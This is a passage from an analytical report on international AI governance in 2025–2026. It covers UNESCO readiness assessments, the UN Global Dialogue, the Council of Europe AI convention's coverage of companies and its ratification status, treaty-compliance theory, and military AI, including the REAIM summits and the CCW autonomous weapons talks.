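These governments had little reason to object to the prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation defines neither practice, so a ministry can call its camera network ordinary policing and its scores a credit register. Another paragraph allows limits on human rights that are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and each government judges its own limits. Objecting would have meant defending mass surveillance in front of a hundred delegations. When the states that a prohibition ought to constrain don't object to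 it, drafters have reason to suspect that it constrains nobody. Still, like the OECD's wording, it gives citizens a phrase to quote to their government.

### The readiness assessment

UNESCO's main tool for implementation is its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which it uses only with interested member states. Researchers collect information on five dimensions: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. The indicators include research spending and the supply of AI specialists. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss the country's priorities in a national consultation. A report then sets out the gaps and recommends policies, and UNESCO uses it to decide what help to offer.

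UNESCO (2025) reported that assessments were under way in more than 70 countries. Outside funders pay for much of this work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has funded projects covering 15 countries, the Japanese government 24 and the European Commission 18, for a total of 57 if none of them overlap.

The findings are often useful and specific. In Chile, poor coordination between ministries made it hard to share data securely. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities failed in rural areas and in local languages. Kenya's assessment found that 17 percent of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44 percent in towns.

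India's AI readiness assessment was one of the larger ones. UNESCO and India's electronics and IT ministry presented the report at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, after eighteen months of research, expert interviews and consultations in several cities with more than 600 people and organisations. According to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, the report credits India with about 16 percent of the world's AI talent and more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010. It also found that India needs stronger laws, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to stop AI from widening social inequality. Its recommendations include expanding access to good datasets and preparing workers for economic change.

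These recommendations are sensible, but a government can welcome nearly all of them. None of the gaps CADE lists concerns social scoring or mass surveillance. A readiness assessment measures whether a country has the laws, skills and equipment to govern and use AI, and a country could score well while using them to watch its citizens. The OECD's index has a similar weakness.

The total of 70 countries is therefore good evidence that governments want UNESCO's help, but weak evidence that they comply with the recommendation. It is also weak evidence of the recommendation's effect, because most governments would want better data and more engineers without it. A second assessment in the same country a few years later would be more informative, especially if it listed which gaps the government had closed and which recommendations it had ignored.

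### From resolutions to a dialogue

The UN General Assembly addressed AI later than UNESCO did. In March 2024 it adopted a US-drafted resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each had well over a hundred sponsors and passed without a vote.

Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written jointly by five civil society coalitions, cites the American text as an explicit call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. This is a generous reading. The Assembly did call on states to refrain from or stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it didn't name any such systems.

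In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad declaration on digital policy in which governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance. Working out the terms took another eleven months. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* dates the resolution to 26 August 2025.

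The Dialogue has a modest purpose: governments and others are to discuss cooperation, exchange good practice and look for common approaches. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) observes that the new bodies do not aim to enforce a universal approach, because differences in politics, values and capabilities are hard to overcome. The Assembly also gave the Dialogue a short mandate. Tanner and colleagues note that it covers only one more session after the first, whereas the scientific panel has three years.

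### Who came to Geneva, and what they wanted

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN counts delegations from 163 countries. Other attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, while Tammsaar said at the close that there were 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Some of the difference is presumably because some figures count people who registered and others count people who attended.

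The United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) goes further and describes the country as absent or peripheral.

During six months of consultations before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and ITU compared the priorities of the different groups. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

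This should worry anyone who hopes to negotiate a safety agreement at the UN. It is hardly surprising, because most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but nearly all have schools and hospitals that could use the technology. A forum that includes every country will reflect that majority's interests. Governments that want safety commitments there will probably have to offer access, training or computing power in return.

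EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the delegations' statements and also finds an emphasis on access, the recurring theme that both fitted the UN's mandate and might produce commitments. Delegations differed on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye and Japan did not refer to human rights either. Delegations also said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace and security.

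### What the co-chairs recorded

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. Its abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

1. AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so closing them needs investment and cooperation.
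3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

This list is a summary by two chairs, and nobody had to vote for it or sign it. The chairs could therefore report convergence where negotiating a text might have exposed disagreement. The third item is an example, because the largest bloc in the room had left human rights out of its statement.

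The list contains no prohibitions either. The civil society coalitions had asked the co-chairs to name uses that call for a ban or moratorium, including biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that meaningfully help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The weapons item is the most relevant to AI safety, and governments might have accepted it more readily than the others. But they would have had to decide how much help is "meaningful" and who would test for it.

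Child protection looks like the most promising subject for a real agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) highlights it among the themes in the summary, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva. Almost no government will defend harm to children. The harm also happens in every country, so every government has something to contribute, unlike with frontier testing.

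### Critics and defenders

Aneja and Gupta accept that the Dialogue gave civil society and poorer countries more room than usual. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They complain that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and that participants rarely identified which companies or governments were responsible for the harms they described. The Dialogue largely left out warfare and domestic surveillance. They also question the assumption that more access to AI is always good for a poor country.

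PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the UN should oversee the production of frontier AI. Its precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1953 two rival powers held most nuclear capability, and an agency with access to their secrets seemed politically impossible. The agency was operating four years later, because both powers had concluded that openness to each other was better than secrecy.

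The comparison is helpful, though perhaps for a different reason. If PassBlue is right about the history, the universal agency became possible once the two leading powers wanted it, and other countries' support could not have replaced theirs. Inspectors also have an easier job with uranium, which they can weigh, than with an AI model, which someone can copy in a few hours.

Defenders of the Dialogue tend to judge it by a lower standard. Several participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues called the outcome a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first genuine chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. The Royal Society's *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* argued in 2024 that a UN forum should give a platform to diverse views as well as seek agreement. By that standard the Geneva meeting did reasonably well. The Center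 on International Cooperation is more demanding, and expects the next co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas when governments meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

Tammsaar seemed to share the critics' impatience. He told the closing session that the gap was in "practical mechanisms", not principles, and that governments should come to New York with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". If the outcome of the second Dialogue names no government that has promised to do a particular thing by a particular date, the process has probably stalled.

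Meanwhile, the UN Security Council, a much smaller body with 15 members, held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, on 23 September 2026. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the American representative warned against any drift towards "global governance". Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose binding obligations on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision.

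### Regional routes

States outside the richer groups can also begin by cooperating with their neighbours. The African Union, which has 55 members, endorsed a *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. It encourages members to write national strategies and adapt their laws, and focuses largely on skills, data and infrastructure. A regional strategy can also help African governments take a common position to the UN, where their 54 votes give them considerable influence.

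The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a more practical text, the *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that design or use AI. It has seven principles, much like the OECD's, and a template that a company can fill in to assess a system's risks and decide how closely people should supervise it. A small regulator can give the template to a local bank within a week, without waiting for parliament to pass a law or for 193 governments to agree. Neither regional text is binding, so a frontier developer in California or Hangzhou can ignore both.

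## Choosing between a treaty and a voluntary text: the Council of Europe convention

Governments can ignore the OECD and UNESCO recommendations without breaking any law. A treaty would bind those that ratify it, but treaties usually take longer to have any effect, and some governments that would accept a recommendation will not ratify a treaty. Drafters have to judge whether a legal duty would change conduct enough to justify having fewer members. The Council of Europe's convention is the only general treaty on AI so far, and its history is largely about how far states will dilute a duty before they accept it.

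### The case for each form

In the standard account, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal rate an agreement on three scales. Obligation is whether it legally binds the states that join. Precision is how exactly it describes the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far the states let a third party, such as a court, interpret and apply the rules. Hard law scores high on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as its score falls on any of them. This use of "soft law" is broader than the usual one, since a binding treaty with vague duties and no court counts as fairly soft.

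Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is easier to negotiate, because drafters need not settle every phrase as if a court might interpret it, and that a government gives up less control by accepting it. They also think it suits subjects where nobody yet knows which rules will work, because governments can revise the rules as they learn. AI is such a subject. The OECD replaced its definition of an AI system within months of seeing that generative AI did not fit it, whereas changing a treaty normally requires the consent of the states that ratified it.

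The main advantage of a treaty is credibility. A government usually needs to win a vote in parliament to ratify one, and its successor remains bound unless it formally withdraws. Other parties can call a broken promise a breach of law, and in some countries the domestic courts can apply the treaty directly. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect states to prefer hard law where one of them could gain a lot by cheating and the others would lose a lot. Two rivals face this risk if each wants the other to test frontier models before release. The risk is small among countries that only want to share a definition, because none of them gains much by using a different one.

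### Whether treaties change conduct

Most states comply with most of their treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, took this as a sign that enforcement mattered less than people thought. They argued that when a state did break a treaty, the cause was often unclear wording or a weak administration, so other states should offer help instead of punishment.

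George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that the promises were shallow. They measure the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A state gains little by breaking a shallow promise, so it complies even if nobody would punish it. As promises get deeper, states gain more by cheating, so larger penalties are needed to deter them.

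Suppose the only penalty for breaking an AI treaty is embarrassment, which a government would pay $100 million to avoid. If the treaty requires developers to test each new model for a week, and the delay costs the country's companies $20 million, the government will enforce the rule. If the treaty requires six months of testing, the delay would cost about $520 million, and the government would do better to let its companies break the rule. Negotiators who foresee this can either add a larger penalty or require only a week. The week is much easier to agree on, and governments will comply with it, so a high compliance rate can result from a treaty that requires little.

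A well-kept treaty can still be worthwhile under this argument, because states also keep demanding promises when they value the arrangement itself, as they can with a trade agreement.

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman, Prativa Baral and colleagues gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments intended. In the other five fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

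These results call for some caution because countries choose which treaties to ratify. A government may ratify because it already behaves well, or because it behaves badly and wants to deflect criticism. Human rights are also hard to measure over time. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors now count as abuse some conduct they would once have overlooked, which can hide real improvement. Still, the results are discouraging for the Council of Europe convention, which is a human rights treaty without penalties.

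Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked through persuasion and changing norms more than through slower legal processes. This is a point in favour of voluntary texts, because governments can persuade each other without waiting for ratification.

### Negotiating the convention

In 2019, the Council of Europe asked a committee to examine whether a treaty was feasible. A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to the European Commission (2025), and ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The negotiation took about as long as UNESCO's entire drafting process. Most of the extra time a treaty needs went into the feasibility work beforehand and ratification afterwards.

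The Council of Europe's 46 members also invited non-members to take part. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the EU and eleven others: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Five of those eleven have since signed the treaty.

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. But in January 2023 the committee limited its drafting group to states that might become parties. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had pushed for this. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) records the protests that followed. The observers could still comment in the full committee, but they could not attend the meetings where governments negotiated the wording.

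Most of the important bargaining was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, had always wanted it to. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities and let each country decide whether to add companies. Euractiv reported that the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel were among those backing the US position, and that the European Commission wanted companies covered.

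The United States had no general federal law on AI, so a treaty with duties for companies would presumably have required Congress to pass one. The EU was about to impose duties on companies through its AI Act and stood to gain if other countries did the same. In December 2023, three months before the negotiations ended, a draft still had competing wordings in brackets.

The other governments chose a compromise that allowed the United States to sign. Had they left it out, the treaty would not have reached the country with the most frontier developers. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way the treaty handles public bodies and companies to the Council of Europe's negotiations with states outside its own human rights system.

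### How Article 3(1)(b) treats companies

Article 3 of the convention requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors that work on their behalf. If a city hires a company to use AI to look for benefit fraud, the convention applies to both.

Article 3(1)(b) covers other private activity and is much looser. A party must "address risks and impacts" from that activity in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It can either apply the treaty's main duties, in Chapters II to VI, to companies as well, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. Neither choice allows it to weaken its existing human rights obligations.

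The Dutch Treaty Database has the full text of three declarations.

| | EU | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | 5 September 2024, on signing | 15 May 2025, on signing |
| Choice for companies | Apply Chapters II to VI | Apply Chapters II to VI | Take other appropriate measures |
| Law it names | The AI Act; other EU law may also apply | None | None |
| Ratified by 27 November 2026 | Yes | No | No |

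Norway made the broadest commitment, in a single-sentence declaration that applies the main duties to private actors without naming a law or an exception. The EU also chose to apply these duties to private actors, but specified that it would do so through the AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. The proposed decision on ratification, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), has the EU implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law, so European companies will notice little difference. The convention might matter later if the EU wanted to repeal parts of the Act, but the convention's duties are so much more general than the Act's that legislators could remove a great deal without breaching them.

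Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's phrase "other appropriate measures" without identifying any. Once Norway ratifies the treaty, it will have to make sure that a job applicant rejected by a private employer on the advice of software can complain to an authority. Ukraine will have to take appropriate measures in the same case, but its declaration leaves unclear whether that means a law, a voluntary code or only an information leaflet.

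The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, made no declaration when they signed, so each must make one if it ratifies. A drafter copying this declaration rule could easily improve it by requiring each party to name the measures it will rely on.

### Duties and remedies

The strength of each duty depends on its wording. One of the strongest is that parties "shall ensure" that people have effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects their human rights. Parties must also adopt or maintain "measures to ensure" privacy and accountability, but their measures on democratic institutions need only "seek to ensure" protection. They must take measures "as appropriate" to promote reliability, and are only "called upon" to let developers test systems in controlled settings.

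The drafters chose the phrase "adopt or maintain" deliberately. The Council of Europe confirms in the explanatory report that a party can meet its obligations with laws it already has, and that guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures may be enough. A government could therefore ratify the treaty, report on its existing data protection and discrimination laws, and comply fully without changing anything. The treaty would have no depth in that country by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure.

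The convention's remedies are more concrete. Suppose a housing office uses AI to decide who gets a flat and turns a family down. The state must have measures to ensure that the office documents the relevant information about the system, that the family can get enough of it to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. But the state owes these remedies only as far as its other international obligations require them and its domestic legal system allows. The convention also creates no international court for the family. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under a separate, older treaty that the EU and the non-European signatories have not joined.

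Parties must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring and documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. The provision on prohibitions is probably the weakest, because it only requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. Governments could already ban such uses without a treaty, though the Council of Europe presents the provision as making "red lines" possible.

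In UNESCO's voluntary recommendation, 193 states agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The much smaller, mostly democratic group that agreed to the binding Council of Europe convention committed only to consider what to ban. Governments accept stronger language when it isn't binding, so a drafter who turns a recommendation into a treaty should expect to lose its strongest commitments.

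The convention offers little for AI safety. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt national security work. It also does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries people about frontier AI happens at that stage, when a developer is training a model and finding out what it can do. However, the research exemption does not affect the parties' duty to exchange information, "as appropriate", on significant risks to human rights and democracy, including risks that have arisen in research. A government that learned of a dangerous result in a laboratory would therefore have a legal basis for telling the others, though the others could hardly enforce the duty.

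### Critics and the drafters' replies

The Parliamentary Assembly approved the draft unanimously on 18 April 2024, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes the Assembly's regret that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". CAIDP saw a potentially significant loophole in this.

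Other critics doubted that the treaty was very binding. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* cites Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought the treaty's opt-in design made it less binding than the signatories claimed. He also suspected that the EU had signed to spread the AI Act's priorities abroad. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions and had staff in the EU's delegation, warned in March 2024 that countries would apply the treaty differently because its provisions were general and largely declarative.

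The explanatory report explains the drafters' choices, although it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. They wanted flexibility because the parties have different legal systems and people use AI in many settings. They intended to make sure that existing human rights apply to AI, not to create new ones. They also avoided rules about particular technologies so that the text would not go out of date.

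The last answer is the most convincing because the OECD's first definition became outdated so quickly. The argument from legal diversity is weaker. It explains why a treaty should let each state choose between a statute and a regulation, but not why a state should be able to choose how far the treaty covers companies. The convention allows that choice because the United States and others would not have signed otherwise. This concession may have been justified, but only if those states ratify the convention.

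### The follow-up body

Once the treaty is in force, the parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems of implementation, recommend how to interpret the text, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The Conference decides the format of the reports and must adopt its own rules by consensus within a year.

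The members of this body are the governments whose conduct it reviews. It cannot fine a party or order it to change a law. Its clearest sanction is to restrict a state's participation in its work, but this is for states that have left the Council of Europe over serious violations of its basic principles and for non-members that commit comparable violations. The drafters surely had in mind Russia, which the Council expelled in March 2022. The treaty is also fairly easy to leave, since a party can withdraw on little more than three months' notice. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, the convention scores high on obligation and low on precision and delegation.

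Each party must also give a domestic body the independence and resources to oversee compliance. If the treaty changes anything, it will probably be through these bodies, because a national ombudsman or data protection authority is better able to investigate a ministry than a conference of diplomats is. If a party's first report lists only laws from before ratification, that is a sign that the treaty has had no effect.

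The best defence of such a general treaty is that it is meant to be a start. It is a framework convention, which parties can supplement with more specific agreements. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was similarly vague, but two years later many of the same states added the Montreal Protocol, with fixed cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals and limits on trade with countries that stayed out. The protocol worked very well, but its negotiators could name the chemicals and measure them, and they had trade restrictions as a penalty. An AI safety protocol would need equivalents for both, such as a list of required tests and a penalty for states that let developers skip them.

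### Why the convention is not yet in force

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified the convention. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe had logged no further ratifications by 27 November.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. According to LexBlog, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from members.

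Suppose Norway, Iceland and Japan all ratified, the last of them on 15 December 2026. That would bring the total to five ratifications, three of them by members (Bosnia and Herzegovina, Norway and Iceland). The three months would end on 15 March 2027, and the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. If Japan, Canada and Uruguay ratified instead, the total would also be five, but the convention would not enter into force because only one of the five would be a member.

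Several websites have misreported the treaty's status. Werner (2024) added an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* in August 2025, reporting that the treaty had enough ratifications and would take effect that November, and listing the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. No country had ratified it, and France has not signed it. The treaty office's list is a better source than news reports, which often treat a signing ceremony as if it made law.

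Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed the convention, none of them an EU country. Seven of the fifteen are candidates to join the EU and will have to adopt the AI Act anyway if they succeed, so their ratifications would bring the treaty into force but provide little evidence of its effect. Bosnia and Herzegovina, one of the seven, ratified it less than eleven months after signing, on the same day as it ratified treaties on organ trafficking and the legal profession.

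Switzerland is taking longer, perhaps because it plans to change its laws first. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify, and according to Swiss OFCOM's *Artificial intelligence*, it will consult in spring 2027 on a draft law with rules on transparency, supervision and risk assessment. A slow ratification that includes such changes may achieve more than a quick one. The United States, whose participation shaped the compromise on companies, signed in September 2024, but ratification would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. If other countries bring the convention into force on 1 April 2027, their first reports will be due in spring 2029, nearly five years after ministers adopted the text.

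## Deciding whether to cover military use

Neither the Council of Europe convention, which is not yet in force, nor the EU's AI Act covers armed forces' use of AI. The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, concern only the "non-military domain". Governments have nearly always left military AI to separate conferences and mostly voluntary pledges, rather than writing a single text for every use of AI.

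### Why negotiators separate the two

The argument for covering civilian and military use in a single text is that civilians and soldiers increasingly use the same technology. A model that finds security flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, and an army can use a commercial chatbot to summarise intelligence reports. This makes it awkward to apply rules that depend on who the customer is.

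Negotiators have had several reasons to separate military from civilian AI anyway, the most immediate of which is legal. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work. Neither body could have written full military rules without a dispute over its own powers.

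Negotiators also have a practical reason to leave out military use. They usually come from digital, justice or foreign ministries and have no authority over weapons. If the text covered weapons, defence ministries would have to approve it, and they would object to many duties that are reasonable elsewhere. For example, a bank can meet a duty to explain automated decisions to the people affected when its software refuses a loan, but an army would have to explain its targeting software to the people it is fighting.

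Governments also point out that international humanitarian law already governs war. It requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever technology they use. This is a good reason to have different rules for military AI, but a weaker reason to leave it out altogether, because humanitarian law gives little guidance on whether a model is reliable enough to use.

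### What the two exemptions leave uncovered

The AI Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military purposes. The member states added national security during the negotiations, which extended the exemption to intelligence agencies.

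The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence from its scope, but its exemption for national security is conditional. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The AI Act attaches no such condition, although the convention's condition mostly refers to obligations that the state already has.

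The EU's exemption is narrower than the convention's because it covers systems with an "exclusively" military purpose, while the convention's covers activities "related to" national security. If a company sells the same camera software to an army and a city police force, the software's purpose is not exclusively military, so the company has to comply with the AI Act. Under the convention, a government could argue that the police use is also related to national security. The explanatory report keeps ordinary policing within the convention, but only where national security interests are not at stake, and in practice each government will decide whether they are.

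| Case | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds targeting software only for an army | Exempt | Outside its scope |
| An intelligence agency uses AI to search intercepted messages | Exempt | The state may exempt it, on condition that it respects international law |
| An army uses a commercial chatbot to plan its supplies | The army's use is exempt, but the company's duties for the civilian product remain | The army's use is outside its scope, but civilian uses remain covered |
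| Border police take over an army's drone software | Covered once the police use it | Covered, unless the state claims a national security interest |

Neither text deals well with general-purpose models. The AI Act's exemption refers to AI systems and does not mention models, which have their own chapter. A developer that sells a frontier model in the EU therefore has duties for that model even if armies are among its customers. But the developer might also make a version without the usual safeguards and supply it only to a defence ministry. That version could be more dangerous than the public one. The developer could argue that the exemption covers it, and the law does not clearly settle whether it does.

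### The military conferences

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a voluntary text. The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the first summit and revised it in November 2023.

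| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 61 at the close | Yes | No |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

The Call to Action was very general. Governments agreed that military AI should be used responsibly and in line with international law, and invited each other to write national strategies. The Seoul text was somewhat more specific. It called for human control over and involvement in decisions about using nuclear weapons, and for preventing AI from helping terrorists and others obtain weapons of mass destruction. China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the text. In A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk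 assessments, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed.

The more demanding promises may partly explain why states left, but the texts were all voluntary and the A Coruña principles were still fairly mild. The United States also had a new government by 2026 that was more hostile to international rules on AI, and some of its allies may have hesitated to endorse a text that it rejected. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the problem in A Coruña as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

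The US Political Declaration is more practical than the summit texts. It says endorsing states should review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train the people who use them, test them throughout their life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A safety agreement could borrow much of this list. But the United States gave up little by proposing it, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated a month before the launch, already required similar reviews and tests. The February version also included a provision on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the November version omitted.

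In December 2024, the General Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI and international security, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Governments could support both measures without agreeing on limits, so the large majority is not much evidence that they agree.

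### The autonomous weapons talks

The most serious attempt at binding rules has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties have spent more than ten years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2023, they asked an expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025).

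The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a definition of these weapons, accepted by 128 countries, and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. However, the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control had been dropped from the text. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

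Most governments agreed. On 29 October, a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The same committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour and Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger against. The majority in the later vote was about the same size, but it no longer included the United States, the country with the most advanced AI industry.

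The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years, with fifteen days of negotiation each year. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The majority replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

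The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened behind closed doors. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about 2 a.m., the parties would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and the word "negotiate". By 3:30 the phrase had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

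The details of the closed meetings come only from Løvold's reports, which are published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. But the general picture is probably accurate, because *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) also reported that negotiators spent hours that night on a handful of words, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

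The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. This is some progress from the 2023 mandate, because the group must now produce a whole instrument and not just elements of one. But the parties have again postponed the question that divides them, and Russia and the United States can each still block a binding protocol in 2028.

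Reactions were mostly gloomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A pro-treaty diplomat told Farge that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

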